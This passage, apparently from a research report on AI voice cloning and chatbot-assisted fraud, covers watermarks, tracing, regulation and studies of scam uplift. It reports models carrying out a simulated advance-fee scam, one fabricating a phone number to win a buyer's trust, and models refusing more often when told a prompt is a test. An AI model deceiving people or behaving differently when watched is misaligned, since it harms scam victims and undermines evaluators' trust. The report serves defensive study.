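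This is far better than a voice detector with a 1% false-alarm rate, but it isn't negligible on a phone network. Software that checked a ten-minute call in 150 separate four-second windows would wrongly detect a watermark in about one call in 690. The readings on real speech may also not behave like fair coin flips, so developers need to measure false matches on genuine recordings, preferably in many languages.

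Requiring all 32 bits would reduce chance matches to one in 4.3 billion. But then a single misread bit would hide the watermark.

### Will the mark survive a phone call?

A watermark is hard to preserve over a phone line. The line cuts off high frequencies and discards detail that listeners are unlikely to miss, which is where a designer would like to hide a signal. Playing the sound through a loudspeaker adds echo, and the network that reads the watermark may then be unable to tell where the message starts.

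There is little public evidence on how well current commercial watermarks handle this, and ElevenLabs' safety page gives no figures. To help work out what watermarks would need to achieve, the table shows how often at least 28 of the 32 bits would arrive correctly if the line flipped each bit independently.

| Bits that the line flips | Watermarks still detected |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 98% |
| 1 in 10 | 79% |
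| 3 in 20 | 46% |
| 1 in 5 | 20% |

Watermark detection can thus go from almost perfect on a slightly damaged call to nearly useless on a worse one. Longer speech helps because the software can read the message several times and take a majority vote on each bit, whereas a few seconds of crying may allow only one reading. With three independent readings, a bit error rate of one in five falls to about one in ten, and detection rises from 20% to 76%.

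A watermark also helps only if someone checks for it. A phone would need software to detect each provider's watermark, unless the providers share one. ElevenLabs now lets other companies' software check for its watermark, according to Fora Soft. Google has been working with Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI on transparency tools that include its SynthID watermark, according to *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026). Apple's involvement is promising because a phone can check a call in progress.

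Labels attached to a file don't help on a phone call, because the line carries only the sound. This applies both to C2PA, a standard for signed information about where a file came from, which ElevenLabs supports, and to the "AI-generated" label that Alania-2 puts in the data it sends with each clip. Alania-2 has no audio watermark yet.

Many tools add no watermark, so a voice without one may still be synthetic. A call with a watermarked voice isn't necessarily a scam, because some people can speak only with a synthetic voice. A bank that blocked every watermarked voice would lock these customers out, so it should treat a watermark as a reason to verify the caller in some other way.

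### Recognising and tracing a provider's own output

Providers can also train a detector to recognise speech from their own models. This is easier than detecting synthetic speech in general, because they can generate as many training examples as they like from each model.

In January 2024, automated calls in a fake Joe Biden voice told American voters not to vote. Pindrop, an audio security company, cleaned up a recording of the call, and ElevenLabs' public classifier then rated it an 84% match with ElevenLabs' own technology, according to Fortune (2024). ElevenLabs banned the account responsible.

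The 84% is the score for one clip, not an accuracy rate, and it came from an improved copy of the recording. ElevenLabs acknowledges in *In focus* that classifiers have limitations, and recommends using watermarks and signed information alongside them. The classifier also helps only when somebody has a recording, which is common for a call to thousands of voters but rare for a call to one grandmother.

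A provider may also be able to trace a clip to the account that made it. ElevenLabs says it can do this with the content it generates, but doesn't say how. A provider could keep a log of everything it generates, or put an account number in the watermark.

A 32-bit watermark is rather short for tracing a clip to one account. If the software allowed up to four wrong bits, an unmarked clip would match about ten out of a million accounts by chance. If it required an exact match, only about one unmarked clip in 4,300 would match any of them. But if the phone line flipped one bit in 20, only 19% of genuine marks would match exactly. A provider therefore needs a longer message with some error correction, or a log to confirm the result.

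In the Biden case, tracing worked only after the calls had gone out. It could still prevent later calls. ElevenLabs doesn't let customers download a clone as a file, so when the company closes an account, the scammer loses every voice in it. If the account has only an invented name and a throwaway email address, the company probably can't trace the scammer any further, so tracing depends heavily on the identity checks at sign-up.

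Logs also reduce privacy for honest users. For a patient who speaks through a synthetic voice, a full log would record every conversation. Another risk is that users are banned wrongly. ElevenLabs users in the EU have six months to appeal a ban, according to ConductAtlas.

### When anyone can run the model

With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the trained network, and anyone with a suitable computer can run it. No company then checks or closes accounts, reads the text to be spoken, or keeps a log. Whoever runs the model also decides whether to keep a list of blocked voices or a consent check.

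Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* proposes a "consent gate", which unlocks cloning only when the speaker says they agree. Such a gate could work well on a website that hosts an open model, but people who run the software at home can remove it. They can also disable a separate program that adds a watermark after the speech is generated. Developers can instead train the model to produce watermarked speech directly, which is harder to undo, though further training might still weaken the watermark.

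The most important decision is what to release, because nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. The makers of Alania-2 kept their cloning model private and published a much smaller one, Antalia-2 Mini, which has a single fixed voice and can't clone. The smaller model's Turkish is no less intelligible, though it sounds less natural. A speech recogniser misheard 1.05% of its words, against 1.44% for the larger model. Many uses of synthetic speech, such as reading articles aloud, need only a fixed voice.

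A developer can also publish most of a cloning system but hold back the encoder that turns a new recording into a voice. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, did this with MegaTTS 3 in 2025. Users could use voices the company had already processed, but had to submit any others for review. Skilled people may be able to train a replacement for the encoder, so withholding it is more likely to delay misuse than prevent it.

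Developers who publish a full cloning model could at least release a large set of its output on the same day. Voice detectors do much better on speech from generators they were trained on, and the release would give detector makers samples to start training with.

Open models weaken the case for safeguards at commercial services but don't remove it. In Müller and Choong's listening game, people detected fakes from mostly open systems more often than fakes from commercial services. Scammers who have to switch to an open model may therefore get a less convincing voice, and they may also have more technical work to do. It is unclear how many would need to switch, since public accounts of the Italian, German and Korean cases don't name the software.

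### What the law requires of developers

The EU now requires providers to mark synthetic audio, but not to check that the speaker agreed to have their voice cloned. Article 50 of its AI Act requires the output to carry a machine-readable mark and to be detectable by software as artificial. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026 and covers audio generators whether or not the law classes them as high-risk, as the law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains.

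A late amendment gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add the marks. That date has now passed. Breaches can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. The act exempts many free and open-source systems from its other rules, but not from the marking rule.

The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary code in June that sets out practical steps for complying with the rules on marking and labelling such content. The code has 190 signatories, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*. The Commission reports that Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the part for providers. The code calls for machine-readable marks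 where they are technically feasible, so its effect on phone scams will depend largely on whether regulators expect a mark to remain detectable after the audio is sent over a phone call.

The act also requires people who call with a cloned voice to say so, unless the use is purely private and non-professional. Notebookcheck quotes Tatjana Halm, a lawyer at the Bavarian consumer advice centre, who points out that fraudsters ignore such rules and that a missing label doesn't guarantee a call is safe. The duty on providers is more useful because regulators can find them and fine them.

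No US federal law requires voice-cloning companies to check consent. The NO FAKES Act would give people a national right over their own voices and require websites to take down unauthorised copies. A Senate committee approved it unanimously in June 2026, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked a quick vote on 30 September, saying it needed stronger protection for satire and commentary. The act is still a bill, according to Fora Soft.

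In the meantime, campaigners are trying to use existing consumer law. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) filed its complaint about Speechify with the FTC and state attorneys general in July, arguing that a safeguard that doesn't work is a deceptive practice. In *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down on AI voice*, Consumer Reports also asks the FTC to resume work on a rule against impersonating individuals. If the complaint succeeds, companies may have to make their consent checks work, though some might promise less instead.

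States have gone further than Congress. Tennessee's ELVIS Act protects people's voices against unauthorised AI copies. California passed a law requiring large AI providers to put a hidden disclosure in synthetic audio, then delayed its start to August 2026.

China's rules come closest to covering the whole sequence of safeguards. Since January 2023, providers of "deep synthesis" services have had to verify users' real identities. Providers that offer voice editing must also tell users to notify the person whose voice they edit and get that person's separate consent. Since September 2025, providers have had to add a hidden label to the data of each synthetic audio file and, in many cases, an audible notice. A user can ask for a version without the audible notice, but the provider must then record who received it and keep that record for at least six months. Telling users to get consent is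 much weaker than checking the voice, and phone lines don't carry the hidden label or any other file data.

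## How much do chatbots and calling agents help scammers, and do their safeguards hold?

Chatbots and automated callers probably help scammers most by doing work that gangs now pay or force people to do, including writing in languages the gang doesn't speak. There is much weaker evidence that they deceive a larger share of the people they contact. Safeguards are inconsistent. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) tested ten current models by asking them to run a simple advance-payment scam, and only one refused every time.

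### Measuring uplift

Uplift is how much more a scammer achieves with an AI tool than without it. To measure it, researchers need to compare how many people fall for the scam in two similar groups, one targeted with the tool and the other with whatever the scammer would really have used instead. Uplift depends on that alternative, so a chatbot adds little to a gang that already has a good script and fluent callers.

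The number of victims, V, is the number of people contacted, N, times the share who are taken in, r. A tool therefore multiplies the number of victims by

V_AI / V_human = (N_AI / N_human) × (r_AI / r_human)

Better persuasion raises the ratio of the r's, and cheaper labour raises the ratio of the N's. If a chatbot is exactly as persuasive as a person but lets each worker handle three times as many conversations, the gang can deceive three times as many people. Most experiments measure only r. The formula holds only if the gang can handle the extra victims. The Dominican callers needed runners to collect the cash, so extra calls would have earned them nothing if the runners were already busy.

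Ideally the count would be of people who lost money, but researchers can't ethically take it, so they count clicks, disclosures or stated intentions.

### Written scams

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) tested phishing emails (messages meant to trick the reader into clicking a link) on 101 people in four groups. Arbitrary phishing emails got 12% of recipients to click. Emails written by human experts and fully automated AI emails each got 54% to click, and AI-written emails with some human help got 56%.

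The human experts achieved the same jump from 12% to 54%, so it does not count as uplift from the AI. With only about 25 people per group, though, the AI's true rate could be about 25 percentage points above or below the experts'. The AI clearly saved labour, because it collected information about each target and wrote the email without help.

For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) worked with Reuters to send 268 chatbot-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers in California. Each person received one to three emails, and 12 people (11%) clicked. Five of the nine different emails drew clicks, according to Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam*.

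This experiment included no human-written emails, so it can't show how much chatbots help scammers, though it is often cited as proof of that. It also doesn't rank the chatbots, according to a reprint of the story in Carrier Management (2025). The volunteers knew they were in a study of emails, which may have made them more careful than usual. One of those who clicked, an 85-year-old retired physician, had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but the bank declined the transaction.

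AI can also add personal detail to scam messages. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), 70 people rated AI-written emails that drew on public social media data as less suspicious than real examples of targeted phishing. But a person who finds an email plausible in a survey may still not act on it.

The best evidence that AI agents persuade better than people comes from a study with much longer conversations. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, had 22 people exchange messages with two new acquaintances for a week, without telling them that one was an AI agent. On the last day, each acquaintance asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI agent persuaded 46% of participants (about ten people), and the human persuaded 18% (about four). Participants also trusted the agent more and sent it most of their messages, and several called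 it a good listener.

Real scammers might have done better than these human partners, who were university staff with six hours of training. The two partners also recommended different apps, and ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out. Even if the result holds, it comes from a week of patient attention, which is of little use to a family-emergency scammer who wants a decision within minutes.

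### Automated calls

A calling agent links a speech recogniser, a language model and a text-to-speech system to a phone line, so software can hold the whole conversation. Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, tested one on 240 paid volunteers, who each played a secretary at an invented company. Each volunteer took three calls, and in one the agent tried to obtain a password, a social security number or the chief executive's direct line.

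It succeeded with 124 people, or 52%. Among those who had received no warning, 77% gave the information away, compared with 33% of those who had received a strong warning about phone scams. Of the 116 who withheld it, 48 put the caller off, for example by suggesting an email to the company's general address. This is similar to the advice to hang up and call back.

About 82% of the volunteers said afterwards that they had recognised the caller as AI, either at once or after a few exchanges. Many of them must have given the information away anyway. But the secrets were fictitious and the volunteers had nothing to lose, so the rates don't apply to real victims. The experiment also had no human callers for comparison. It is more informative about cost. A scam call cost about $0.39, and a successful one between $0.50 and $1.16.

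A much larger study, *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026), did include human voices. In it, 4,100 American adults each heard one recording or read one transcript of a scam scenario and said whether they would comply. Across all the AI scams, 16.5% answered "yes" or "unsure". The highest figure, 36%, was for a cloned voice posing as a sister in distress.

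The team's own summary, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, reports that the best AI voices matched human ones in many of the tests. A human voice asking for a donation got 33%, close to the cloned sister's 36%. The two calls also used different stories, so the 36% can't be credited to cloning alone. How persuasive people found the caller predicted their answers better than whether they thought the voice was human. Nobody in the study was actually deceived, because participants were only imagining a call from a sister, and they had time to think about it.

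*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) came closer to a real family-emergency scam. Seven pairs of relatives or friends took part in test calls that used a cloned familiar voice and appeared to come from a trusted number. The combination was highly persuasive, but the study was too small to give a useful success rate, and it changed the voice and the number together, so it couldn't separate their effects. The number may have mattered a good deal. *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (Tu, Doupé and colleagues, 2019) reported ten experiments on 3,000 university participants who had no warning, and found that a faked caller ID significantly increased how often people gave away their social security number.

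Another often-quoted figure comes from *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (Fang, 2024), which tested whether agents could carry out the steps of a scam, such as operating a bank's website. The agents succeeded 36% of the time overall, and between 20% and 60% depending on the scam, according to Biometric Update's *Is deepfake detection software ready for voice-enabled AI agents*. The test didn't measure persuasion. Today's agents would probably do much better at operating the website, but we can infer little from that about how many people would hand over their details.

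### What scam centres use chatbots for

Scam centres in South-East Asia are a large part of the industry. Squire cites a UN human rights report estimating that hundreds of thousands of trafficked people are forced to run online scams. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025, most of them survivors of trafficking. From late 2024 they also asked about AI, and all 34 people interviewed in that period said ChatGPT was part of their daily work.

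The workers copied text in and out of the chatbot by hand for three routine tasks: translating messages, making rough drafts sound more fluent or upper-class, and drafting replies from the victim's chat history. They used it to write to victims in Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian. Translation probably helps the most, because it lets the centre target countries whose languages its workers don't speak. Learning a language such as Portuguese would take a worker longer than the few weeks needed to practise a friendly tone.

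Automation had not gone much further. Some centres had tried generating opening messages or letting one worker run several chats at once, but nobody described software that ran a whole scam. Insiders said that trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for the AI. Senior staff also personally handled the last stage, when the victim pays.

These were romance and investment scams conducted in writing. The interviewees came through charities and personal contacts, so they are not a random sample. Translation should help just as much with the fake WhatsApp messages in the Italian cases. It helps less on the phone, where a gang needs either a fluent speaker or a calling agent that speaks the language.

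How quickly this changes depends on labour costs. In one division of about 300 people, 87% did the early chatting, the part software could most easily take over. Heiding and colleagues estimate that a human caller on US wages would lose $27 an hour, while the three most profitable AI systems would earn between $1 and $3. But scam centres don't pay US wages, and an AI system earning $1 to $3 an hour would have to call around the clock for 226 to 655 days to repay about $16,000 in development costs. Written scams are cheaper to automate. In Squire's test, the models' fees came to about 2.5 cents per simulated payment.

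AI companies publish threat reports about criminals they find on their services. According to Heiding and Lermen, OpenAI has reported disrupting more than forty malicious networks. Such a count shows that criminals use the product and that the company catches some of them, but it doesn't measure how many more people they deceived because of it. Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) write in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* that incident reports rarely identify the model or describe how its defences performed. A company also sees only its own customers, so its figures don't distinguish a gang that moves to another service from one that gives up.

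### Why scam text is hard to refuse

A message in which a grandson says he has had an accident and needs money is harmless in itself. Whether it is fraud depends on who sends it to whom, which a chatbot usually can't see. Heiding and Lermen make the same point about email, where an honest message and a malicious one can have identical wording. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-scam conversations through three widely used moderation filters, which flagged none of them.

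Chatbots are therefore better at refusing openly criminal requests. Mai and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested 14 models with 20,088 prompts about romance scams, CEO impersonation and identity theft. In 88.5% of cases, the model refused or gave only general information, and 67.5% of the answers were no more useful than a basic web search. The second figure is only a rough measure of how much chatbots help scammers, because experts estimated what a search would find and no human scammers were tested with and without a chatbot. The models are from 2025 or earlier.

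Those results are reassuring about chatbots teaching people to commit fraud, but a scam centre that already has playbooks needs staff rather than instruction. Squire, of the security company F-Secure, tested whether models would carry out a scam themselves. Each model played a seller who offers free furniture and wants the delivery fee in advance. The instructions set out the seller's terms without calling them a scam. The same model also played four kinds of buyer, from credulous to guarded. The table shows how each model's 120 conversations ended, leaving out those in which the buyer walked away or nothing was settled.

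| Model playing the seller | Refused, or warned the buyer | Buyer paid in advance | Buyer to pay only on delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Muse Spark | 55 | 58 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 13 | 99 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 25 | 88 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1 | 104 | 2 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0 | 102 | 10 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 0 | 92 | 1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 0 | 90 | 29 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0 | 89 | 12 |
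| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 78 | 41 |

Claude Opus took money in only 25 conversations, although its refusal rate alone would put it near the bottom with the rest. This is because it usually agreed to payment on delivery, which leaves the scammer with nothing. In 133 conversations, the buyer paid even though the seller had identified a possible scam in its written reasoning or messages.

The guarded buyer wanted proof that the seller was a real, traceable person, and paid far less often than the others. Kimi invented a phone number in 16 conversations with this buyer, who paid in all 16. Human victims make the same mistake when they check a caller's story using a number the caller supplied.

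The buyers were language models whose instructions mentioned a simulation, so the overall payment rate of 61% is not an estimate for real people. A model that is suspicious when it plays the buyer will also look safer as a seller. The test does show that most current models will do this work in English.

Refusals also depend on the request as much as on the model. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had to leave OpenAI's GPT models out of the simulations in *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* because the models always refused to play a scammer at the first turn, but GPT-6.1 Sol Pro never refused Squire's furniture task. Grok, by contrast, has moved toward refusing. An earlier version wrote some of the emails that older volunteers clicked on in 2025. A refusal rate from one test, or from last year's model, is therefore a poor guide to whether a scammer will be refused.

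### Do chatbots refuse less in other languages?

Refusals can be weaker in low-resource languages, but this varies a great deal between models. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) measured how often four open-weight models refused harmful prompts of many kinds, not just scams. These are the rates in the condition closest to ordinary use:

| Model | English | Hindi | Bengali | Tamil | Telugu |
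|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 72% | 80% | 76% | 75% | 92% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81% | 76% | 70% | 65% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 76% | 79% | 78% | 60% | 64% |
| Sarvam-M | 82% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 77% |

The two Qwen models refused harmful requests much less often in Tamil and Telugu than in English. Sarvam-M, from an Indian company, refused at almost the same rate across languages, which suggests that developers can close the gap if they train for it. Gemma refused more often in Telugu than in English. This may not help Telugu speakers, because a model that understands a language poorly might also refuse harmless requests, and these rates cover only harmful ones.

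All four models refused more often, in every language, when told outright that the prompt was a test. Qwen3's refusal rate in Kannada, another Indian language, rose from 64% to 89%. Published refusal rates may therefore be higher than the rates scammers encounter.

Older commercial models also differed in *A Framework to Assess Multilingual Vulnerabilities of LLMs* (2025), where Gemini refused consistently across eight languages but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 refused much less often in Sinhala, Bengali and Javanese. Their makers have since replaced all of these models.

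Yuan and colleagues made a rare comparison between languages that is specific to scams, though both languages, Chinese and English, are high-resource. They paired eight models as scammer and victim in 18,648 simulated conversations. Just over a quarter of the Chinese conversations and about a fifth of the English ones broke down (calculated by subtracting the other outcomes), mostly because of a model's safety rules. So these models were, if anything, slightly more cautious in Chinese. Neither this study nor the other two measured refusals of scam requests in a low-resource language.

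### Watching accounts and limiting calls

A provider can detect scams by reviewing a whole account that it would miss by checking messages one at a time. One plea from a grandson isn't evidence of fraud, but two hundred pleas with different names and the same bank account are hard to explain innocently. The workers whom Gressel and colleagues describe pasted in their victims' chat histories, which should give a provider plenty of evidence. But each worker's account may look like that of someone who is dating several people and struggles to write in Spanish. Monitoring also means that software, and sometimes staff, read the private conversations of honest users.

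As with voice-cloning services, a ban achieves little if the scammer can open another account under an invented name. Bans are more useful when the provider also shares details it found, such as phone numbers, payment accounts and web addresses. A scammer can switch chatbots in an afternoon but may need days to find another usable bank account. South Korean banks, phone companies and police already exchange such details.

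Companies that sell calling agents could verify each customer's business, cap the number of calls from a new account, and make every agent announce that it is AI. Some legitimate users' agents still don't announce this. In May 2026, a radio presenter in Brisbane needed several minutes to realise that "Daniel", a property sales assistant, was software, according to the ADM+S Centre's *AI cold-calling “real estate assistant” raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (2026). An announcement alone would probably not protect people much, since most of Figueiredo and colleagues' volunteers recognised the AI and half of the group still gave the information away.

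### When the scammer can switch

Each safeguard loses some of its force if the scammer can go elsewhere, but they don't all lose the same amount.

| Safeguard | If the scammer changes provider | If the scammer runs an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Work only if the new model also refuses | Weak, since others can retrain the model not to refuse |
| Account monitoring and bans | The new provider starts without the history | No effect on a private computer |
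| Sharing phone numbers and bank accounts | Still works if banks and phone companies take part | Still works |
| Limits on calling services | Work if other services have similar limits | Phone companies can still limit or block the calls |

Open-weight models are good enough for much of this work. In Mai and colleagues' tests, two models that other people had retrained to remove their safeguards produced ready-to-use material in 22.5% of answers, compared with 5.6% across all models. One of the two was a version of Llama 3.1 small enough to run on a gaming computer. Several of the models that took the most money in Squire's test are also open-weight. But many people rent such models from hosting companies instead of running them at home, and those companies can monitor and close accounts just as OpenAI can.

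Fear of being watched evidently also limits which chatbots scammers will switch to. The scam centres told workers to avoid Chinese chatbots because they feared government surveillance, even though several good ones were available. If Western providers were equally good at spotting scam accounts and reporting them to the police, some centres might go back to slower or clumsier translation.

Chatbot providers will find it almost impossible to block scammers' translation requests without also blocking honest ones. A migrant writing to a landlord and a scammer writing to a widow both ask for polite, fluent Italian. A chatbot that refused to translate affectionate or urgent messages would turn away many honest people for every gang it stopped. To catch this use, providers have to look for suspicious patterns across an account's activity, and banks have to look for suspicious payments.
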